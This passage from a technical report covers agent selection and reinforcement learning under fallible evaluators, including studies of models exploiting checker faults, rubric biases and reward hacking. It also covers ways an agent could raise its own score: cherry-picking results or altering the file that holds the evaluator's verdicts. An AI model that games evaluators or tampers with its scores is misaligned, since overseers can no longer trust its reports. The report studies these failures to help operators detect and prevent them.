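| 100 | less than 1 in 10²⁰ | 2% |

In the natural-gradient column, the better option's chance of being picked shrinks so fast that the system may never try it. The chances of picking the worse option in each round multiply to about 24%, so roughly one run in four would never try the better option. Chung and colleagues proved that this probability is above zero for any negative baseline and any fixed step size.

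They proved that with two options, the plain update converges to the better one whatever the baseline, but they warn that it can stay stuck for a long time first. They did not prove that the plain update can fail permanently.

Choosing a baseline to reduce noise is not a reliable fix. In another test, with three options worth 1, 0.7 and 0, some runs settled on the option worth 0.7 even with the baseline that makes the updates least noisy. This happened because that baseline can fall below 0.7, and the updates then reinforce the second-best option. Raising the baseline by 0.5 made the updates noisier, but all 15 runs in the plot found the best option. The runs that subtracted the current average reward also found it, but more slowly.

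The more general fix is to keep trying every option. Chung and colleagues proved that natural policy gradient converges to the best option, with any bounded baseline, if two conditions hold. First, the system must correct each update for how often it actually samples the option. Second, t × ε² must grow without limit, where ε is the smallest chance that any option has of being sampled in round t. A minimum chance that stays fixed or falls more slowly than 1/√t meets the second condition, but one that falls in proportion to 1/t does not.

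### Why the plain update eventually escapes

*Small steps no more* extends the favorable result for the plain update to any number of options, without a baseline. Its proof starts from the pattern in the last column above. Even if the system picked the same option every time, the combined chance of picking any other would fall no faster than in proportion to 1/t. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so with probability one the system eventually tries another option, and keeps doing so.

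At least two options therefore stay in use forever, and the best option must be one of them. If the system stopped trying the best option, that option's preference would settle at a finite value. The worst option still in use earns less than the average, so its preference cannot keep rising. The best option's chance of being chosen would then stay above a fixed fraction of that worst option's chance, so the system would have to try the best option again, which is a contradiction. Once the best option stays in use, the other options' chances shrink relative to its own, one after another, starting with the worst.

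This result describes the limit and doesn't specify how long the best option will take to get ahead. In simulations with four options, all ten runs found the best one quickly at learning rates of 1 and 10. At a rate of 100, one of the ten runs was still stuck after a million steps, and at a rate of 1,000, three were.

Those rates are so extreme that the warning may look academic, but the simulated rewards had very little noise, with a standard deviation of only 0.1. An evaluator that returns +1 or −1 produces a standard deviation close to 1 when an agent is right about half the time. Baudry, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Does Stochastic Gradient really succeed for bandits?*, used exactly such rewards, for two options with acceptance rates of 55% and 50%. In 10,000 runs at each learning rate, they counted how many had done worse than choosing at random:

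| Rounds | Rate 0.05 | Rate 0.1 | Rate 0.2 | Rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.7% | 2.3% | 7.6% | 19.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 1% | 5.4% | 17.6% |
| 20,000 | 0.06% | 0.5% | 3.6% | 15.5% |

The theorem applies to every column, and the shares of failing runs fall over time. But at a rate of 0.5, most runs that were failing after 5,000 rounds were still failing after 20,000.

A fallible evaluator can easily produce close acceptance rates for agents whose accuracy differs a good deal. For example, if it accepts 15% of wrong outputs and rejects 35% of correct ones, agents that are right 80% and 70% of the time have acceptance rates of 55% and 50%.

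### How small the learning rate has to be

Baudry and colleagues measured the effect of slow learning as regret, the total reward lost compared with always using the best option. For two options, they found a learning-rate threshold close to the gap between the mean rewards, which is 0.1 in the table above. Below this threshold, regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds, T, but above it regret can grow much faster, roughly in proportion to T^(1 − gap/rate). *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) finds a similar split in a continuous-time version, where the algorithm converges at every fixed learning rate but is guaranteed low regret only when the rate is small.

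Random evaluator errors multiply the gap by J, so an evaluator with J = 0.5 halves the safe learning rate for two agents. The designer rarely knows the gap in advance. For two options, Baudry and colleagues suggest a rate of √(log T / T), which depends only on T, the planned number of rounds. For 20,000 rounds, the rate is about 0.02.

With more agents, the learning rate has to be smaller still. In *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, Lattimore (2026) studied two good options of nearly equal quality among many poor ones. Both good options gain at first, but the one with a small lead by luck gains faster. By the time the poor options have faded, it has nearly all the probability, even though it may be the slightly worse of the two. Lattimore proved that the system can then fail to recover within the planned number of rounds unless the learning rate is at most about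 the square of the gap between the two good options. Under that rule, an evaluator with J = 0.5 cuts the safe rate to a quarter because it halves the observed gap.

The proof uses a continuous-time approximation, but simulations of the ordinary update show the same behaviour. The problem seemed to disappear with only three options, so it matters most for large pools of agents. The loss per round is small if the two leaders are almost equally good, though most of the work still goes to one of them by chance.

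No available theorem gives a designer a rate that is both safe and practical. Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, proves low regret for the ordinary update if the learning rate is at most

(smallest gap)² / (120 × largest gap × log(rounds × options))

With seven agents, 10,000 rounds, rewards of 0 or 1, and gaps between 0.1 and 0.5, this condition limits the learning rate to about 0.000015. At that rate, no preference could move by more than 0.15 over the run, so the system would hardly learn anything. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and larger rates often work well. A designer has to find those rates by simulating many runs and counting the failures, since an average over runs can hide failures.

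### What the theorem leaves out

*Small steps no more* assumes that each agent has its own preference. Many systems instead calculate preferences from shared parameters, such as weights on speed and risk, so rewarding one agent also raises the preferences of agents with similar features. The paper leaves this case open.

The Santander system may well be such a case. Suppose each agent had its own preference, the learning rate was 0.05, and the favourite started with a 26% chance. Even if the favourite was always right and every rival always wrong, the average update would raise that chance to at most about 97% after 250 rounds. The reported final concentration in fraud detection rounds to 100%, which suggests shared parameters or some other departure from the plain update.

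The theorem also assumes that each agent's average reward stays fixed. If an agent or the evaluator changes, the argument has to start again from the system's current preferences, which may be very lopsided.

The theorem's most serious limit for anyone relying on a fallible evaluator is that "best" means the option with the highest average score. In the bank's audit, the evaluator accepted more of agent B's outputs than agent A's, although the two were equally accurate. If that persists, the theorem guarantees that B's chance of selection approaches 100% over more rounds, though early luck may favour A for a while. The same would be true if B were somewhat less accurate than A but the evaluator still accepted more of its outputs.

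### Whether the dominance is irreversible

The collapse into one agent is irreversible in some systems but not in others. A system that uses natural policy gradient with a committal baseline can stay stuck forever. Under the plain update with separate preferences, dominance that began with luck is temporary, at least in theory. The theorem holds from any starting point, so even a system that has almost stopped selecting the better agent will return to it if the evaluator ranks that agent first.

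Returning to the better agent can take longer than the system will be in use, as with the 25,000 rounds calculated earlier for a system that starts with a 99.9% chance of picking the worse agent. An operator who notices the problem can quickly reset the preferences to equal. This works well if the cause was early bad luck or an evaluator that has since been repaired. If the evaluator still scores the wrong agent higher, the system will drift back to that agent.

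### When favouring early winners helps

Favouring an early winner can also improve selection, even when luck explains much of the early result. *Selecting the Best when Selection is Hard* (Drugov, Meyer and Möller, 2022) studies a firm that must promote one of two employees. The firm compares them in two stages and sees only who did better each time. It can give the winner of the first stage a head start in the second, and it promotes whoever wins the second.

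Let h be the difference in ability and β the head start. G(x) is the probability that the random difference between their performances is below x. If ability matters equally in both stages, the firm promotes the abler employee with probability

G(h) × G(h + β) + (1 − G(h)) × G(h − β)

The first term covers the case where the more able employee won the first stage, and the second covers the case where the less able one won it by luck.

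Suppose the random difference follows a normal distribution with a variance of 0.5, and the difference in ability, h, is 0.5. With no head start, the firm chooses correctly 76% of the time, the same as if it had held only one stage, because the second stage alone decides the outcome. A head start of 0.56 raises this to 82%, because the loser of the first stage now has to win the second by more than 0.56. A head start of 2 lowers it back to 76%, because the second stage then almost never changes the outcome. Drugov and colleagues proved that the best head start stays above zero even when luck matters far more than the difference in ability.

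The result depends on strict conditions. There are two candidates and two stages, the first stage is fair, and the random differences are symmetric and follow the same distribution in both stages. The firm sees rankings but not margins, and it measures both candidates again in the second stage, whatever happened in the first.

A selection system usually fails to meet the last condition, because the early loser gets few further trials and has little chance to overturn the first result. A biased evaluator violates the condition that the first stage be fair. The system also has less need for a head start, because its log can hold every score. If the firm in the example could see the margins, it would add up each employee's performance over both stages and choose correctly 84% of the time. An operator can do much the same by giving each agent an equal number of trials and comparing acceptance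 rates, provided the evaluator treats the agents alike.

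## Errors that favour the wrong agent

If the evaluator is more lenient with one agent than another, the worse agent can have the higher acceptance rate, even when J is positive. Collecting more evidence then increases confidence that the worse agent is better.

### When the ranking reverses

Suppose the evaluator is strict with agent A and lenient with agent B, perhaps because B explains its answers fluently and A only states them.

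| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 80% | 65% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 5% |
| Youden's index (J) | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Share of verdicts that are right | 82% | 83% |
| Acceptance rate | 66% | 76% |

With each agent's own error rates, the usual formula gives an acceptance rate of 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.66 for A and 0.4 + 0.55 × 0.65 = 0.7575 for B. The evaluator therefore puts B almost 10 percentage points ahead, although B is the worse agent. This happens even though J is positive for both agents and the evaluator judges their work correctly about equally often.

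*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* splits such a difference into two parts. Applied to this example, with a for true accuracy,

acceptance rate of B − acceptance rate of A = leniency − J(A) × (a(A) − a(B))

leniency = (FNR(A) − FNR(B)) × a(B) + (FPR(B) − FPR(A)) × (1 − a(B))

Leniency is the extra share of B's outputs that the evaluator accepts because its error rates for B differ from those for A. The ranking reverses when leniency exceeds A's true lead multiplied by J(A). Here leniency is 0.15 × 0.65 + 0.3 × 0.35, or about 20 points, while A's true lead of 15 points multiplied by J(A) is only 10.5, so the ranking reverses. The higher false positive rate alone would produce an exact tie, and the lower false negative rate alone would leave A slightly ahead, so the reversal requires both.

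Agents with similar accuracy are the easiest to misrank, because 1.4 points of leniency erases a true lead of 2 points. But the bias in this example can overcome much larger gaps. With the same error rates, B would stay ahead of A until B's accuracy fell to 47%.

The next table shows how often B would have the higher acceptance rate after equal numbers of trials, counting a tie as half.

| Trials per agent | With a perfect evaluator | With this evaluator |
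|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22% | 69% |
| 100 | 0.8% | 94% |
| 500 | less than 0.001% | 99.97% |

After ten trials, luck still gives the better agent a chance of about one in three. After 500, it has almost none.

A learning system drifts the same way. With the plain update, a learning rate of 0.05 and equal chances for both agents at the start, the average path gives B 95% of the work after about 1,270 rounds. Over those rounds, the acceptance rate rises from 71% to 75%, while true accuracy falls from 72.5% to 66%. An operator who sees only the scores would conclude that the system is improving. An audit that pooled equal numbers of outputs from both agents would give a J of 0.58, which would not alert the operator either.

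An evaluator can rank the worse agent higher even if it is equally strict with both agents on every task. Suppose a new agent solves 20 out of 100 tasks that the old one fails, and fails 10 that the old one solves, so it is 10 points better. If the new successes are on difficult tasks where J is only 0.3, and the losses are on easy tasks where J is 0.8, the new agent's acceptance rate is 2 points lower than the old one's, since (20 × 0.3 − 10 × 0.8) / 100 = −0.02. This happens because the evaluator is worse at recognising successes on the difficult tasks, where the new agent improved.

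### How often judges favour the wrong system

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* compared judges' errors on 20 pairs of successive coding agents, using software tests as the reference. Three language-model judges scored each pair, and in 32 of the 60 comparisons the judge's errors differed detectably between the two versions. In eight, the judge's scores indicated that the newer version was better, but the test results could not establish this. The judges also accepted more of the failed fixes when a more capable agent had written them. This bias favours the more capable agent, so it will usually exaggerate a real lead rather than reverse it.

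One judge reversed a nine-point gap between two customer-service agents because it penalised a procedural habit that doesn't affect the benchmark's reward. The reward is based on the final state of a database, so an agent could follow a bad procedure and still score well by reaching the right state. Whether the judge was wrong depends partly on what the company wants from its agents.

The choice of judge can change a ranking. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five models judge 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers on which human users had also voted. They ranked the nine chatbots by each judge's verdicts and compared the results with the ranking from the human votes. The two closest judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, each put 2 of the 36 pairs of chatbots in the opposite order to the human ranking. The furthest, GPT-6 Luna, reversed 15.

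Han and Kim also tested how many verdicts a judge needed to identify the human preference reliably, using 23 pairs of chatbots where that preference was clear. Haiku and Flash-Lite needed 25 verdicts on 22 of the pairs, often fewer than the number of human votes required. Luna failed on 16 pairs at every sample size they tried, up to 100 verdicts, because its overall preference was either the opposite of the voters' or too weak to detect. Users' votes reflect taste as well as correctness, so a judge that disagrees with them is not always wrong. This may explain why the small Haiku matched the voters better than the larger Claude Opus 5.5 did.

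### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues studied how systematic reward errors affect a model in training. They used sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can check exactly. They built faults into the checker that gave the rewards and tracked the model's true accuracy with an exact checker.

They trained two main models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps each. At every step, the model wrote four answers to each of 64 new problems. The table shows the accuracy of a single answer on 500 further problems.

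| What the checker did | Qwen | OLMo | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6% | 16.2% | |
| Checked exactly | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepted a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejected a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejected correct answers that used a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepted answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
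| Accepted any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepted any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

In a delay, true accuracy rises more slowly but ends near the ideal. In a plateau, it improves and then stalls at a lower level, and in a collapse it falls. "Delay" is a generous label for OLMo with random false negatives, which was still 13.5 points short of the ideal. The plateaus are also worse than they look, at least for Qwen, because it scored 53.3% without any training when the researchers made its choice of words less random.

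Training plateaued when the checker accepted answers within 10% of the truth, because the false positive rate approached 100% by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, so GRPO had almost no differences in reward to learn from. The "Certainly" fault also led to a plateau, because the model put that word in front of mostly sound reasoning. The "python" fault was far worse, because the model followed that word with invented code output instead of sound reasoning.

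### What predicted the outcome

To separate harmful triggers from milder ones, Egashira and colleagues defined the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

C(t) = average of A* over the answers that contain t

A* is the answer's score relative to its group, calculated as in GRPO but from the exact checker's verdicts. C(t) is positive if answers containing the trigger are right more often than the others. For instance, if two of four answers are right, each right answer has an A* of +1 and each wrong one −1. A trigger that appears in both right answers and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of 1/3.

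They then trained OLMo 51 times, each time with a checker that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. All the phrases appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's answers. Four examples show the pattern:

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | True accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
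| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus whether they were frequent or rare, since the model learned them along with correct reasoning. The other two phrases have nearly the same negative conditional advantage, but only the frequent one, "reason step by", destroyed the model's accuracy. The model repeated its instructions and never answered. It dropped the rare phrase, "let me verify", as it improved.

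Gupta and Joshi summarise this result as conditional advantage multiplied by initial frequency. The four examples do not fit a single product, so the two factors have to be considered separately. For "let me verify", the product is slightly negative and training went well, while the two examples with positive products had losses of about 20 points. Before training, a developer could measure both factors using a sample of answers and a trusted check, but only for triggers the developer already suspects.

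The checker's initial error rate was a poor predictor of the final result. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of wrong answers that the checker accepted by allowing only those on one side of the correct answer. This lowered the initial false positive rate but made the final result worse, especially for OLMo. A one-sided range seems to teach the model to guess too high or too low. A checker that rejected every correct answer in English began with a false negative rate close to 100%, yet it only delayed training, because Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector.

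The same fault can affect two models differently. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so the fault that ruined the other models didn't harm it. The fault also has to reward wrong answers reliably to do harm. When the checker accepted only half of the wrong answers containing "python", the two main models stopped exploiting it and trained almost normally.

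These results held across three random seeds, and a 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. But the researchers chose the faults themselves, and the task was simple arithmetic, so the experiments show what effects systematic errors can have but don't measure how common those effects are in practice.

### Occasional access to a trusted evaluator

Egashira and colleagues also replaced the faulty checker with the exact one at regular intervals. Using the exact checker at every tenth step was enough to turn the plateaus into delays, but preventing the collapse required using it at every second step.

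In most cases the model kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then accepted everything, so only the exact checker still affected training.

This remedy would not work as well for choosing between fixed agents, because the faulty evaluator keeps scoring them differently. In the example of A and B, if the trusted evaluator scores one round in ten, B still leads by about 7 points in average acceptance. A would lead only if the trusted evaluator scored more than 39% of rounds.

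Fixing the agents also changes which faults are dangerous. Suppose an evaluator accepts every correct output and any wrong output that contains a certain phrase. Agent A is wrong 20% of the time and never uses the phrase, so the evaluator rejects all of its wrong outputs. Agent B is wrong 35% of the time, so it scores higher than A only if the phrase appears in more than 43% of its wrong outputs. If only A uses the phrase, the fault increases the better agent's lead. In selection, the close counterpart of conditional advantage is therefore whether the agents that benefit from a fault are also the more accurate ones.

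### A leaky test suite that did little damage

Errors in real evaluators can be much less harmful than these artificial ones. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 Python tasks under two conditions, with five runs of 400 steps in each. One condition rewarded programs that passed the original MBPP tests, and the other used the much larger extended suite. Zhang preregistered the main comparison and the criterion for success.

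The original tests produced 8.37 points more reward during training than the extended tests did. When both models were scored with the extended tests on 292 other tasks, the one trained on the original tests was only 0.20 points worse. The upper limit of that estimate was 0.75 points, half the preregistered margin of 1.5.

That margin was generous, though. Training improved the models by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on one set of new tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 on the other, so a loss of 0.75 points would be about a third of the total gain. The result is good evidence against a collapse, but it does not rule out a moderate loss.

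The small effect is still surprising, since just under half of the wrongly rewarded programs contained real bugs (45% and 63% in two other model families). Zhang argues that training selected mistakes the model already made and did not teach it to exploit the tests. The share of rewards that went to false positives rose only from 14.5% in the first quarter of training to 15.2% in the last. On the task that leaked the most, all 55 confirmed wrong programs were different, so the model had not settled on a single trick. Runs of 800 steps with the two other model families also showed no growth, although a moderate rise in one of them could have gone undetected.

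A missing test on one task rewards a particular bug in that task, but the same bug earns nothing on other tasks, so there was no general trick to learn. The grading shortcuts that appeared during agent evolution, however, worked on nearly every task.

Zhang's pre-launch audit predicted well which tasks would produce false positives during training. It ranked the tasks by the share of the untrained model's passing programs that failed the extended tests, and this ranking had a correlation of 0.80 with the ranking by false positives during training. False positives made up 45.9% of the rewarded programs on tasks that the audit had flagged and 2.1% on the other tasks. About half of the false positives came from 18 of the 250 test suites.

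The extra 8.37 points had little effect on what the model learned in training, but they could matter more in selection, where the score itself decides which agent gets the work. The same leak could reverse a ranking if the evaluator accepted one agent's mistakes more often than another's. The risk is smaller if all the agents make similar mistakes. Zhang found that the leakiness of individual tasks correlated at 0.69 to 0.75 between the three model families, which suggests that much of the undeserved reward would be common to all three.

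### Choosing for one agent with another agent's results

An evaluation can also favour the wrong candidate even when every verdict is correct. *Repairs for Whom?* (Liao and Liang, 2026) studied agents that had failed a multi-step task. A repair goes back to one step, replaces the agent's action with a different one, and lets the agent continue. Developers often test repairs with a different model, typically a stronger one, and keep the repair that works best for that model.

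The value of a repair for a given agent is

net gain = chance of success with the new action − chance of success with the original action

The chances of success with and without a repair both depend on which agent completes the task. In one failed household task, the best repair for the deployed agent, Qwen2.5-7B, was to go to the fridge at the very start. The larger Qwen2.5-14B already succeeded from that point without help, so the repair gained it nothing. Going to the fridge helped it most at step 20.

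Liao and Liang chose repairs using five runs per candidate, by either the deployed agent or a substitute. They then tested the chosen repairs on the deployed agent in separate runs. The table compares the loss from using a substitute with the value of selection, which is how much better repairs chosen from the deployed agent's own runs worked than random ones. Results are given as the chance of success for ALFWorld and τ²-bench (customer service), and as reward from 0 to 1 for WebShop, a simulated online store.

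| Environment | Deployed agent | Substitute | Loss | Value of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| ALFWorld | Qwen2.5-7B | Its own retrained versions | 0.55 to 0.60 | 0.71 |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| τ²-bench | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B | 0.03 | 0.10 |

Running the substitute more times did not solve the problem. In ALFWorld, 20 runs of the 14B model per repair led to an average gain of 0.63, the same as one run of the deployed agent. Five runs of the deployed agent led to a gain of 0.82.

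Part of the reason is that a stronger model often succeeds with or without the repair, so its results are a poor guide to which repair a weaker agent needs. But the two models also sometimes needed different repairs. Liao and Liang retested both repairs on 37 failures where a different one had worked better for each model. On average, the 7B agent did better by 0.33 with the repair that had worked better for it before, and the 14B model did better by 0.18 with the other. Because they selected only cases where the models differed, the retest shows that such differences exist but not how common they are.

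The worst substitute for the agent was its own successor. After one round of further training, the agent's chance of success from the tested points rose from 12% to between 21% and 46%. The new versions then did about equally well with repairs whose results had differed widely for the old one. Test results therefore apply only to the version tested, even if later versions keep the same name. Collecting an agent's own results takes fairly few runs. On the main ALFWorld set, using three runs per repair instead of five lost only 0.02.

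### When the criterion is wrong

A misspecified reward applies an accurate test to the wrong quality, whereas the repair study applied one to the wrong agent. Suppose a rubric gives 90% of its weight to including the right points and 10% to avoiding false claims. Agent C scores 90% on the first and 40% on the second, and agent D scores 70% and 100%. A judge that applies the rubric perfectly gives C 85 points and D 73. If the owner is most worried about false claims, a more accurate judge cannot help, because the rubric ranks C first.

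Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar imbalance in the rubrics they used to train a model on medical questions. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that require correctness or forbid something carried 8.6%. Training raised the share of criteria met from 27.6% to 42.5% for the first kind, but the share for the second kind fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

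A panel of three frontier models served as the reference for comparing a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. With the weak judge, the panel rejected 39% of newly rewarded criteria early in medical training and 65% by the end. With the stronger judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%, so the stronger judge fixed most of the errors in applying the rubric.

The stronger judge fixed much less of the damage to the answers. On a seven-point scale, judges without the rubric rated overall quality 2.26 points lower after training with the weak judge and 0.95 points lower after training with the stronger one. With the stronger judge, panel members preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not. Conciseness fell most, by 2.91 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85.

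The judges without a rubric were language models too, and may have had their own bias against long answers. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training setup only once and did not test whether rebalancing the rubric would fix the problem. Still, the same frontier models gave opposite verdicts with and without the rubric, which makes the rubric a more likely cause than a weak judge.

The kind of error in a rubric also matters. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which reversing the criteria cut a model's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while omitting some lowered it only gradually.

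A common way to detect exploitation is to compare the training judge's scores with a stronger judge's over time. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) treats a widening gap as the warning sign, because a fixed bias shifts a judge's scores by a constant amount and so can't widen the gap. This is sensible for tracking one model, but in a selection system a constant bias towards one agent can reverse the ranking from the first round without widening the gap. The operator therefore also has to compare this gap across agents. Neither comparison reveals a bad rubric if both judges use it.

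### Whether a candidate can reach the error and repeat it

Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. An error does the most damage when the model can find it and then reproduce it. This explains how an evaluator that accepts "python" can ruin a model while a test suite that misses some bugs barely affects one. The models could write "python" in any answer and earn a reward each time. They could also write code with bugs that the tests missed, but each bug earned a reward on only one task.

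Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested how quickly a model starts to exploit an evaluator's error. They gave a judge a known bias, such as a bonus for certain words or for self-praise, and trained Qwen3-4B on its scores. The model began to exploit the bias after 68 to 478 steps in six of eight experiments. It never did so in the other two, probably because it almost never produced the favoured feature by chance.

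The model began exploiting a bias sooner when the favoured feature was already more common in good answers. In the instruction-following experiments, exploitation began at step 116 for the favoured words, which were slightly more common in good answers, and at step 478 for self-praise, which was more common in bad ones. The bias that took longest to appear also did the most harm. On a separate test, the model scored 33.3 after training without an added bias, 27.3 with the favoured words and 23.7 with self-praise. A short pilot could therefore miss the more harmful bias even if it revealed the milder one.

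How often an agent repeats a wrongly rewarded behaviour also depends on how reliably it can produce that behaviour. Wang and colleagues found that exploitation of a bias towards a strict answer format spread much more slowly than exploitation of the other biases. When they asked the model to use that format, it succeeded only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the behaviours favoured by the other biases.

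The error rate still matters among errors of the same kind. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the answer key contained wrong answers that the model tended to give. The model could not create such errors, but they lowered accuracy by 1.5 points when 10% of the key was wrong and by 9.8 points when all of it was.

With fixed agents, an evaluator fault that has been harmless for months can start to determine the ranking once someone adds an agent that, on many tasks, makes the mistakes the fault lets through. The evaluator and its measured error rates for the existing agents need not have changed.

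## When agents can influence their own scores

The evaluator faults described so far do not depend on what the agents do. An agent or its developer can also try to raise the agent's score by focusing on what the evaluator measures and neglecting the rest, choosing which results to submit, or altering the process that produces the score. For example, a fraud-detection agent might write longer explanations because the evaluator scores them higher, submit only the cases it is sure about, or change the file that holds the evaluator's verdicts.

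If a version of an agent happens to do any of these things and scores better as a result, the selection system will favour that version, whether or not the agent intends to deceive.

### Putting effort into the measured task

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard model of this problem in 1991 in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. In their model, an employer wants a worker to do several tasks but can pay only for what it can measure.

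Suppose there are two tasks, and the worker puts efforts t₁ and t₂ into them. The employer measures only the first, with random noise of variance σ², and pays α for each measured unit on top of a fixed wage. The worker's personal cost is

cost = t₁²/2 + t₂²/2 + c × t₁ × t₂ − k × (t₁ + t₂)

Here c is positive if effort on one task makes the other more tiring, and k is the worker's own interest in the job, which produces some effort without any reward. The worker adds effort to each task until the strain of another unit, minus k, equals the reward for it, so t₁ + c × t₂ − k = α and t₂ + c × t₁ − k = 0. With c = 0.5, raising α by 1 adds 4/3 of a unit of effort to the first task and takes 2/3 of a unit away from the second.

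The reward that is best for the two parties together is

α = (b₁ − c × b₂) / (1 + r × σ² × (1 − c²))

where b₁ and b₂ are the values of a unit of effort on each task, and r is how strongly the worker dislikes uncertain pay. With b₁ = 1 and c = 0.5, the best α is:

| r × σ² | Unmeasured task worth 0 | Unmeasured task worth 1 | Unmeasured task worth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (exact measurement) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
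| 4/3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |

The measurement gets noisier from top to bottom and misses more of what matters from left to right. The best reward gets weaker in both directions. In the last column it is zero even if the measurement is exact, because the effort a reward would draw away from the second task is worth as much as the effort it would add to the first. This result depends on the two tasks competing for effort. If work on one makes the other easier, with c = −0.5 and both tasks worth 1, the best reward for an exact measurement rises to 1.5.

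In a selection system, the learning rate corresponds to α. The update multiplies the learning rate by the reward, so halving the rate has the same effect as halving every reward. Each extra point of score then brings an agent less work over the life of a contract, which gives its developer less reason to chase the score. A lower rate also gives auditors more time to notice a problem. In the earlier example of a lenient evaluator, the worse agent took 95% of the work after about 1,270 rounds at a learning rate of 0.05. At a quarter of that rate, this would take about 5,100 rounds.

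The analogy is imperfect. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, α determines where the worker's effort settles, whereas a learning rate mostly determines how fast the system moves. The agent with the highest average score still eventually wins unless something prevents it, such as a penalty for moving far from equal shares. A designer also usually can't use the model to calculate a learning rate, because b₂ and c are rarely known. The noise term carries over only loosely, because software doesn't need compensation for uncertain pay, although noisy scores are still a reason for a low rate.

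Holmström and Milgrom also recommend giving easy-to-measure tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different workers. For example, a bank could have one agent flag suspicious payments, with a strong reward for accuracy, and another explain the flags to customers, with a weak reward or none.

### Choosing which results the evaluator sees

An examinee who picks the questions, or a researcher who gives a new treatment to the healthiest patients, gives the evaluator selected evidence. Such evidence is often misleading, but an evaluator who knows about the selection can allow for it. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) shows that whether this evaluator learns more from selected evidence than from the same amount of random evidence depends on the distribution of the noise.

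Suppose each result is an agent's ability plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and a good agent's ability is one unit above a poor agent's. The evaluator sees a single result, either a random one or the best of ten, and accepts the agent if the result is above a cutoff. For each type of noise in the table, the evaluator uses one cutoff for a random result and another for the best of ten, chosen so that it accepts a poor agent equally often in both cases.

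| Noise | Evidence | Accepts a poor agent | Rejects a good agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | One random result | 30.9% | 30.9% |
| Normal | Best of ten | 30.9% | 9.1% |
| Exponential | One random result | 36.8% | 0% |
| Exponential | Best of ten | 36.8% | 27.3% |

With normal noise, very high values are rare, so the best of ten results tends to fall within a narrow range, which makes differences in ability easier to see. Exponential noise never lowers a result, so a low enough result proves that the agent is poor. But the best of ten results is rarely low, so an evaluator who sees only the best result rarely gets such proof.

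Di Tillio and colleagues give an exact condition for when selection helps an evaluator that sees a single result. Let F(x) be the probability that the noise is below x. If log(−log F) curves downwards everywhere, as with normal noise, choosing the best from a larger number of results always helps the evaluator. If log(−log F) curves upwards everywhere, as with exponential noise, choosing from more results always hurts. Selection is neutral only for the Gumbel distribution, where log(−log F) is a straight line. Even with normal noise, the evaluator loses if it sees only results above a fixed threshold, rather than the best of a fixed number.

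The evaluator has to know how many results the agent chose from. In the normal example, the right cutoff for a random result is 0.5 above the poor agent's ability. If the evaluator didn't know it was seeing the best of ten results and kept that cutoff, it would accept a poor agent 97.5% of the time.

When outputs are scored as correct or wrong, the effect of extra attempts on the gap between agents' scores depends on how good the agents are. Suppose agents make ten attempts at each task, can tell which attempts are correct, and submit a correct one if there is one. Agents that are right 10% and 20% of the time per attempt submit correct outputs 65% and 89% of the time, so the gap grows from 10 points to 24. Agents that are right 60% and 80% of the time both submit correct outputs more than 99.9% of the time, so the evaluator can't tell them apart. An agent that is right 10% of the time and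 makes ten attempts outscores one that is right 60% of the time and makes one attempt. Its score is accurate for the submitted outputs but is a poor guide to how it would do with a single attempt. An operator should therefore give all agents the same fixed number of attempts and log the discarded ones.

### Altering the score itself

The best-known formal treatment of the third route is Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In their model, a learner moves between states, and each state has a true reward between 0 and 1. The learner sees only

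observed reward = C(s, true reward)

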